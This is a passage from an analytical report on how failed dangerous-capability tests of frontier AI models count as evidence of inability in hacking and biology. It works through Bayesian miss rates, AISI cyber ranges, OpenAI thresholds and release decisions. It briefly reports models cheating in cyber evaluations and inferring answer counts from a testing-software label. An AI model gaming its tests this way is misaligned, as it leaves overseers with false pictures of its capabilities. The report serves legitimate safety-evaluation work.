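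Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded every time at simulated network attacks. On challenges about avoiding detection, it succeeded only 52% of the time, almost exactly the same as Sol. In OpenAI's list of skills, consistency can serve for spreading damage "and/or" avoiding discovery, so this result isn't strictly an exception to the claim as written. But it suggests that a model can reach OpenAI's highest level of hacking ability without improving at stealth.

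Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges. But OpenAI's experts saw the same model defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two evaluators may have used different targets, budgets or definitions of "fully hardened". Still, a developer who relied only on Irregular's hardest challenges would have recorded a failure by a model that OpenAI considers Critical.

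Elicitation also affected the earlier results. OpenAI found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max much better at hacking than its predecessors, partly because the model can keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Irregular didn't have time to experiment fully with this feature. In its tests, the model did no better than the older GPT-5 and solved none of the six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one.

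### Paired results from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on both isolated hacking tasks and complete simulated attacks, so its results allow a rough count of exceptions to necessity claims. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network.

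| Model | Isolated tasks | Attempts that completed the range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Solved 90.5% of expert tasks within five attempts | 1 of 10 before release, 3 of 10 later |
| GPT-5.4 | Solved 71.4% of expert tasks within five attempts | None |
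| Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to GPT-5.3-Codex | None (16 steps on average) |
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 | None (about as far as Opus 4.5) |

These figures come from three AISI publications, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from OpenAI's published GPT-5.5 results.

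Every model here that completed the range was also very good at the isolated tasks, so there are no obvious exceptions. However, these count as only two models, because the two versions of Mythos Preview are too closely related to count separately. With no failures on the isolated tasks among two models, the 95% upper limit on *m* is 78%, and someone who began with no opinion about *m* would now expect it to be about 25%. Assuming a baseline failure rate *c* of 0.9 and a prior of 20%, a failure on the isolated tasks would lower the prior to 6.5% if *m* is 25%, but only to 18% if *m* is 78%. Only the newer Mythos Preview completed AISI's second range, so the evidence there comes from a single model.

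Even the finding of "no exceptions" depends on the pass mark. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest isolated tasks under AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, but did so on the sixth only after AISI removed the limit. GPT-5.5 would therefore have failed a precursor test that required reliable success on all six under that limit, even though it has completed the range. With one of the two able systems failing, the upper limit on *m* would rise to 97%.

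The range also makes exceptions less likely because the route to the goal is a fixed chain of exploits, so a model can't bribe an employee or buy a password instead. However, the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing it shows little more than an ability to attack small, weakly defended networks. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which could make some successes misleading.

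The results are better evidence that isolated skills aren't sufficient. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the isolated tasks at all four difficulty levels but got no further through the range than the older Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 solved most of the expert tasks but never finished the range. This suggests that *c* may be well below 1 among unable models of similar strength.

### A range of posteriors for the High claim

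The table below applies these findings to a model that missed at least one of OpenAI's three thresholds. All its values for the prior, *m* and *c* are assumptions except the zero in the top row, which follows from reading OpenAI's wording literally.

| Case | *m* | *c* | Posterior from 10% | Posterior from 20% | Posterior from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions, perfect tests | 0 | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
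| Favourable | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Unfavourable | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8.5% | 17% | 45% |

The favourable case requires the three tests together to miss only one able system in 20. That is about the lowest rate anyone could defend, because failing any one test is enough to clear a model. The middle case is close to the 25% estimate from AISI's two able models, although AISI used different tests. The unfavourable case allows for near misses and weak elicitation. It uses a lower *c* because GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 met all three of OpenAI's thresholds but could not finish AISI's range, which suggests that strong but unable models often pass.

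GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed two thresholds, and Irregular's results were consistent with this, so it seems fair to place the model between the favourable and middle cases. GPT-5.2-Codex belongs nearer the bottom of the table because it narrowly missed one threshold and was closely related to a model that OpenAI soon decided to treat as High. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a reviewer could reasonably have lowered the estimate only slightly from the prior.

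Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2-Codex was High, so the decision to clear it may have been correct, but the evidence for that decision was weaker than the word "necessary" suggests.

### Laboratory skill and the novice

In biology, the High level concerns help for novices, and the Critical level concerns help for experts or full automation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesizes that, for novices, one of the main bottlenecks to creating known severe threats is learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how dough should feel when it is ready. This necessity claim is more careful than the cyber one, because "one of the main bottlenecks" allows for the possibility that some people get past it in another way.

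Scholars disagree about how firm this bottleneck is. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even well-funded weapons programmes struggled because the know-how they needed belonged to particular people and teams and was hard to pass on through documents or equipment. On this view, a novice with excellent written instructions would usually still fail.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), reply that AI safety assessments have assumed this without good reason. They point to people who completed complex technical projects without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made the explosives for his 2011 attack. They also argue that much of the supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words, and models available in 2024 could already supply it accurately.

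The failures of historical programmes may overstate the difficulty today, because those programmes didn't have an assistant that could answer questions at every step. The evidence on the other side is also limited, because making explosives takes different skills from growing living things, and judging a model's instructions to be accurate doesn't show that a novice can succeed with them.

This dispute affects how to interpret the precursor tests, because developers test tacit knowledge with written questions. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that written words can't convey the know-how, a chatbot won't remove the bottleneck however well it answers. That is reassuring, but the reassurance doesn't depend on a failed test. If Brent and McKelvey are right that success doesn't depend on insiders' know-how, a model could fail questions about that know-how and still help a novice, so *m* would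 be high. A failed written test is strong evidence only if novices need the know-how and a model can pass it on in writing, a view between these two.

### What the novice trials measured

In the laboratory trial, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

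The result supports a bottleneck, because 94% of the novices didn't finish. But nine people without laboratory experience did finish, which is evidence that prior skill isn't strictly necessary. They may have acquired the skill during the tasks. An actor with enough time and materials might do the same, so anyone who claims the skill is necessary should specify whether it is needed at the start. The core tasks were also only a harmless model of part of the work involved in causing harm.

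Because so few people finished, the trial is weaker evidence about AI than its size suggests. If an "able" system is one that doubles a novice's chance of finishing, the trial's counts are about 0.4 times as likely with an able system as with one that makes no difference, using the completion rate that best fits each hypothesis. An assumed prior of 20% that the system is able would fall to about 9%. If "able" means tripling the chance, the ratio is about 0.14 and the posterior about 3%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 and modest evidence against a moderate one.

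Results on written tests are stronger. In the study that CSIS cites, a frontier model clearly helped non-experts write feasible protocols, and AISI has reported that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. So a model can do very well on written tests without measurably helping novices at the bench. To estimate *m*, a developer would need written-test scores from systems that do help novices at the bench. The trial didn't identify any such systems, so there are no able systems from which to estimate *m*, and its upper limit is 100%.

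### How OpenAI's biology thresholds work

OpenAI gives models four written tests of laboratory knowledge. The table shows Astra's results. Astra refuses many of these questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
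| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra fell short of one threshold, but OpenAI still treats it as High. Under the rule for hacking, a model must excel on every test to be rated High, so Astra would not have received that rating in biology. The biology approach has a lower miss rate because a single failure isn't enough to clear a model. It also produces more false alarms, and OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies might show that the High rating was unnecessary.

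The ProtocolQA results support this caution. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking also scored below 54% on it, and OpenAI treated all three as High in biology. Either these models can help novices and ProtocolQA failed to detect this, or they can't and the other tests gave false positives. Astra's results are also odd, because it failed on well-known published protocols but succeeded on unpublished ones, which are supposed to be harder. For some of the coding models, OpenAI turned off web browsing during ProtocolQA so that they couldn't look up the answers, although a real novice would have a browser.

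Whether Astra passes the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions, so Astra's two scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. It needed to know only 10 of those 16 answers to reach the threshold. It answered 38 of the other 44 questions correctly (86%), so it would probably have passed unless the refused questions were much harder. A developer who used only the raw score of 63% would have recorded a failure caused by safety training.

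### The design tests for Critical

OpenAI still relies on the necessity claim to clear models at the Critical level. It hypothesises that the bottlenecks for experts include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. It gave Astra four tests, in which the model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it doesn't need to treat the model as Critical. The version it tested was trained not to refuse, which removes one common reason that a capable model fails a test.

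One result was fairly close to its threshold, at 0.528 against 0.600. The others were further off, such as 0.40 against 0.60 and 0.45 against 0.75. For three of the tests, OpenAI admits that setting a threshold is difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Thresholds can also change considerably. On an older protein-binding test, OpenAI proposed a threshold of 50% for GPT-5.5 but later gave it as 30%.

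That older test also shows how a failure can mislead. Astra scored zero on it, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Each question had one right answer among five candidates, but the models weren't told how many to pick. OpenAI noticed that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the testing software, and it has since retired the test. Astra's zero may partly reflect how many candidates it chose, so it is less reassuring than a zero would normally be.

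All four current tests concern design, so they tell us little about the other bottleneck, ideation. They could also fail together for the same reason, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would exaggerate the evidence. Two kinds of exception seem plausible:

- Experts could use specialised design software and turn to the general model for something else. The researchers who made working bacteriophages did their design work with specially trained models.
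- A model could help an expert to plan a project without being able to predict the results of experiments. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on its written tests, and concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a serious concern.

Both of these make a very low *m* hard to defend, though neither shows that a general model has given an expert dangerous help while failing the design tests. With *c* at 0.95 and a prior of 20%, the posterior is 1.3% if *m* is 0.05, 7.3% if it is 0.3 and 19% if it is 0.9. All of these inputs are assumed, and no observation of an able system favours one value of *m* over another.

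### Comparing the claims

In the table, a system counts as able if evidence other than the precursor tests or the developer's own label shows its ability. The priors, all 20%, and the ranges for *m* and *c* are assumptions.

| Skill or test said to be necessary | Able systems with known results | *m* | *c* | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated hacking skills, for completing AISI's corporate range | 2 | 0.05 to 0.78 | 0.9 | 1.4% to 18% |
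| All three OpenAI tests, for High in hacking | 1 (GPT-5.5) | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 1.3% to 17% |
| Written laboratory tests, for helping novices | 0 | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.3% to 19% |
| Biological design, for Critical | 0 | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.3% to 19% |

The posteriors are similar because the ranges for *m* are wide in every case, though for different reasons. In hacking, capable systems exist and evaluators can examine them safely in simulations, so each new one's results on the isolated tasks narrow the range. In biology, no capable system has been identified, and fully demonstrating the ability would mean causing the harm. Harmless laboratory trials could help with the claim about novices if a future model clearly improves novices' results. An equivalent for the design tests is harder to identify.

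The best-supported necessity claim in either field follows from the Critical definition itself. One half of that definition requires a model to write working exploits for hardened software, so a model that can't write them doesn't meet that half. Isolated hacking skills are plausibly near-necessary for a simulated attack, and the little evidence there is fits that view. The requirement to pass all three of OpenAI's tests is harder to defend, because each test adds ways to miss a capable system. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is not Critical in biology depends most on a value of *m* that nobody has measured.

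## Deciding whether a failed test is enough, and reporting it

A developer who can't measure the miss rate *m* can still work out how low it would have to be. Rearranging the rule for updating odds gives:

largest acceptable *m* = *c* × (tolerated odds ÷ prior odds)

The tolerated odds are the highest probability of capability that the developer will accept, written as odds, so 1% becomes 1 to 99. With a prior of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a baseline failure rate *c* of 0.9, the largest acceptable *m* is 0.9 × (1/99) ÷ (1/4), or about 3.6%. A failed test is then enough only if at most one able system in 28 would fail it, for whatever reason.

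The probability of capability that a developer should tolerate depends on how much damage a wrong decision would do. Suppose that releasing a capable model without safeguards would do 100 times as much damage as adding unnecessary safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worth adding once the probability of capability exceeds 1%. For a catastrophe the ratio is much larger, so the tolerated probability should be lower. The developer should set this limit before testing, because afterwards it's easy to choose one that the model meets.

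In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) plan small drug trials with the same formula that gives an upper limit on *m* when no able system has failed. Up to 31% of patients starting the cancer drug cisplatin can expect permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. To be 95% confident that *m* is below 3.6%, a developer would need 81 able systems that all pass the precursor test. The table gives figures for other priors, with *c* still at 0.9.

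| Prior | Largest *m* to reach 1% | Able systems needed, none failing | Largest *m* to reach 0.1% | Able systems needed, none failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 16 | 1.7% | 174 |
| 20% | 3.6% | 81 | 0.36% | 830 |
| 50% | 0.91% | 329 | 0.09% | 3,324 |

If one able system does fail, the 81 becomes 129. If *c* is 0.5 instead of 0.9, it becomes 147.

A developer could settle for 80% confidence, for which 44 systems would be enough. Carter and Woolson accept lower confidence in pilot studies because a controlled trial nearly always follows, but a developer about to release a model may have no later trial to catch a mistake. The developer could also use a best guess for *m* instead of an upper limit. Someone who began with no opinion about *m* would estimate it at below 3.6% after 26 passes and no failures. That is a fair central estimate if the 26 systems are independent and resemble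 the able systems of interest.

### When nobody has 81 able systems

Only two models have proved able on the UK AI Security Institute's corporate range, and none have in biology, but the developer can still break the problem into parts, some of which are measurable. Suppose that 2% of models with the skill fail the test, and that able systems without the skill fail it 95% of the time. To keep *m* below 3.6%, no more than about 1.8% of able systems can lack the skill. A reviewer can then ask the experts whether they believe that fewer than one in 50 systems capable of the attack lack the skill. If 4% of models with the skill fail the test, *m* would be too high even if every able system had the skill, so the developer has to repair the test before the reviewer asks the experts.

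A weak test may also be enough if the prior is low. With *m* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.9, a failure brings the probability below 1% if the prior is below about 4.3%. The Frontier Model Forum describes relative capability assessments, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already judged safe. These are usually enough for models well behind the frontier, but they are less reliable near a danger threshold, where a small benchmark gain could reflect meaningful progress towards the dangerous capability.

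If neither approach works, the developer should report that the failed test lowered the probability, but not to the tolerated level. The developer can then gather more evidence or act without more evidence.

### Choosing the next evidence

Suppose a model has a prior of 20% and fails a test with *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.9, so its posterior is 5.3%. About 5% of able systems lack the skill, and 16% of those that have it fail the test anyway. The table compares some next steps, using invented figures and assuming that the model fails any further test.

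| Next step | Assumption | New posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Improve elicitation and repeat the test | Only 4% of able systems with the skill now fail; *c* falls to 0.85 | 2.5% |
| Add a test that uses the same set-up | 80% of able systems that failed the first test fail this one, as do 95% of unable ones | 4.5% |
| Add a test that fails for different reasons | 20% of able systems that failed the first test fail this one, as do 90% of unable ones | 1.2% |
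| Study exceptions on harmless tasks | 1% of able systems lack the skill, not 5% | 4.5% |
| Run a threat simulation | 10% of able systems that failed the test fail the simulation, as do 98% of unable ones | 0.6% |
| Adopt safeguards | No new evidence about capability | 5.3% |

Improving elicitation works well here because the test causes most of the misses. The Forum distinguishes three kinds of limits, which are problems that testers can easily fix, such as poor prompting, limits that particular adversaries might overcome, and more fundamental limits. Testers should fix the first kind before drawing any conclusion. Whether the second kind counts as inability depends on the actor in the threat task. Better elicitation may also lead the model to pass, and the developer then learns that the failed result was wrong before relying on it.

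Studying exceptions adds little in this example because so few able systems lack the skill. The study would be much more useful if experts had no idea whether 1% or 20% of able systems lacked it. A finding of 20% would raise the posterior to 8.1%. The developer can also reuse the finding for later models, as long as the threat task and the available tools stay much the same, whereas testers have to repeat the elicitation for every model.

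Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain why a second test should differ from the first. In the terms used here, their formula is:

P(unable | fails both) / P(unable | fails first) = P(fails second | unable, fails first) / P(fails second | fails first)

The left side is the factor by which the second failure raises confidence in inability. The numerator on the right can't exceed 1, so the factor is large only if the denominator is small. The second failure should therefore be likely if the system is unable, but not almost certain given the first failure alone. In the example, a model that has failed the first test has a 94% chance of failing a second test with the same set-up, and an 86% chance of failing the one with a different set-up.

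Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by how much they could change confidence or break the argument's logic, how likely they are to prove correct, and how much work it would take to resolve them. Repeating a test with a larger token limit may take a day, so it should come before a trial that takes months, even if the trial would give stronger evidence.

### Threat simulations

A threat simulation reproduces a large part of the threat task from start to finish. Novices might attempt a harmless version of a laboratory procedure with and without a model, or an agent might try to find and exploit new flaws in a software test environment. According to the Forum, a simulation can show that the risk is low without assuming that a particular skill is a bottleneck. The simulation can allow participants to work around a missing skill as an attacker could, for example by buying a password or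 asking a friend.

The measurement problem remains, because a capable system can fail a simulation too. Suppose a system succeeds in one attempt out of 20 on average, and the attacker in the threat task gets 50 attempts. The system has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so it is dangerous. But it also has a 60% chance of failing every attempt in a simulation that allows only ten. The Forum advises caution about negative results because a larger sample or a slightly different scenario might have revealed the capability.

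Simulations are also less realistic than they look. Testers often have to use stand-ins for the dangerous steps, for legal and safety reasons. The organisers of a laboratory trial supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which real attackers would have to arrange themselves. These simplifications, like the lack of defenders on simulated networks, make success easier, so a failure is more reassuring and a success less alarming. A simulation that forbids a route open to real attackers has the opposite bias. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold for hacking, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evaluations would.

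Cost is the main reason not to simulate everything. The Forum suggests that developers might run large studies periodically and apply the results to representative models, instead of repeating them for each release. But those results become outdated quickly, so a null result for models from mid-2025 is weak evidence about models released at the end of 2026.

Simulations also identify the able systems needed to estimate *m*, since those are the systems that succeed, and this may justify the expense. The Forum also recommends using simulation data to set the pass marks for narrower tests.

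### Adopting safeguards without settling the question

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of measures against misuse and theft of the model, without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need because Opus 4 had clearly done better than its predecessor on key tests. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed that the model did not need them.

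OpenAI took similar precautions with Astra in August 2026, before it concluded that the model was Critical in hacking. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them. This would have been reasonable even if later tests had shown that Astra wasn't Critical, because OpenAI had to decide based on what it knew in August. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* reports a broader policy, under which OpenAI would treat all its future models as though they could reach High in hacking.

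With this approach, the developer doesn't have to defend a very low *m*, but does need separate evidence that the safeguards work. A modest inability argument can still help. If the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing against people misusing an able model, and the posterior probability that the model is able is 5.3%, the chance that the model is able and its safeguards fail is about 0.5%. That is below a tolerance of 1%, which neither the failed test nor the safeguards could meet alone.

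Safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that its protections may occasionally interfere with legitimate requests. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can try to remove its built-in protections, so the cautious choice may be to withhold the weights.

### A reporting template

A report on a failed precursor test should let a reader repeat the calculation and see where to disagree. The template below covers an invented model called Heron and the attack on a power company described earlier.

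| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat task | A technical non-expert with Heron, a laptop and a small budget interrupts a power company's control software within three months and fifty attempts |
| Necessity claim | Few systems able to do this contain a model that can't find unreported flaws in industrial software |
| Test and result | Twenty exercises with a pass mark of four; Heron solved one |
| Tolerated probability | 1%, fixed before testing |
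| Prior | 10% to 30%, central estimate 20%, from five outside experts who hadn't seen the result |
| *m* | 0.09 to 0.42, central estimate 0.16. Two of 30 models known to have the skill failed the test. The experts thought that between 3% and 40% of able systems would lack the skill, with a median of 10%, and that 95% of those would fail |
| *c* | 0.65 to 0.95, central estimate 0.85. Of 20 similar models that failed a simulated attack, 17 failed the test |
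| Posterior | 1.0% to 22%, central estimate 4.5% |
| Assumption that matters most | The share of able systems that lack the skill. Raising it from 3% to 40%, with everything else at its central estimate, raises the posterior from 2.6% to 11% |
| Finding | The failure is evidence of inability but isn't enough to release Heron without safeguards |
| Reopen if | A new tool or larger token limit brings Heron to four exercises; a system completes the simulated attack after failing the test; attackers cause this harm without finding a new flaw; another developer releases a model that could supply the skill; or six months pass |

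One end of the posterior range comes from setting every input to its most favourable value and the other from setting every input to its least favourable, so the truth probably lies between them. The developer finds the assumption that matters most by changing one input at a time across its range and seeing which moves the posterior furthest.

The entry for *m* also shows that the test's reliability is the first thing to fix. At the central estimates, *m* can be at most 3.4%, but two of the models known to have the skill, or 6.7%, failed the test. Even if every able system had the skill, the test would be too unreliable to clear Heron. The testers should read the logs of those two models before arguing about bought passwords.

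The reopening events should be specific enough that someone will notice them. The Forum recommends updating threat models in response to incident reports, security research and new capability results. A single exception can change the estimate a lot when there is evidence from only a few able systems. The earlier estimate of about 8% for *m*, based on ten able systems that all passed, rises to 15% if an eleventh fails. With a prior of 20% and *c* at 0.9, this raises the posterior from 2.3% to 4.1%.

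### The dispute over numerical confidence

Critics object that figures like these make rough opinions look more precise than they are. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Holloway, found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence in a safety argument would be trustworthy in practice. People who proposed these methods usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer rather than an experiment.

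Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods and showed that small changes to the original examples could produce absurd results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one case in which confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. The odds calculation does better on this kind of check. In the earlier example, cutting confidence in the expert's necessity claim from 99.9% to 50% raised the posterior from 0.014% to 6.5%. But that is only one more example with a plausible result, and nobody has shown that developers can estimate *m* accurately.

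Under Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, assessors can assign numbers only after they have resolved specific doubts. If a doubt proves correct, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. If it proves mistaken, the developer records why. The work is finished when the assessors are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

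Their example from the Second World War shows why the order matters. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, because planes with heavy engine damage hadn't come back. Counting the holes more precisely would not have corrected for the missing planes. Similarly, a developer who suspects that a token limit caused a failure should raise the limit and repeat the test rather than add two percentage points to *m*.

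The logical part of Bloomfield and Rushby's method requires each conclusion to follow from the claims beneath it. When a skill is only near-necessary, "few able systems lack this skill, and this system lacks it" doesn't entail that the system is unable. The developer could try to rule out every exception, but it is more realistic to change the conclusion to "the probability that this system is able is below 1%". Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting a probability inside the claim when a decision needs an explicit number. Reviewers can then challenge the prior, *m* and *c* as separate claims.

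They are more sceptical about probabilities that assessors assign to an argument from outside it. They say the absolute values of these probabilities "carry little significance" except for comparing arguments. They have also stopped recommending the two methods behind Barrett and colleagues' 99.3% figure for general use, partly because the results hardly depend on the argument's structure. But a board making a release decision needs to know whether an argument is strong enough, and it can't learn that from comparing one argument with another.

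Avoiding numbers can also be dangerous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this alongside the *Challenger* disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

Taken literally, "cannot" also means a probability of zero. No likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero, so a developer who meant it literally would have to remain unconvinced even after watching the model carry out the threat task. Nobody would, so readers have to guess what small probability "cannot" stands for. In Heron's case, reporting only 4.5% would be false precision. A report that gives 1% to 22%, and explains that the range is wide mainly because of disagreement about how many attackers need the skill, shows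 a board what the experts know and why it shouldn't yet release the model without safeguards.
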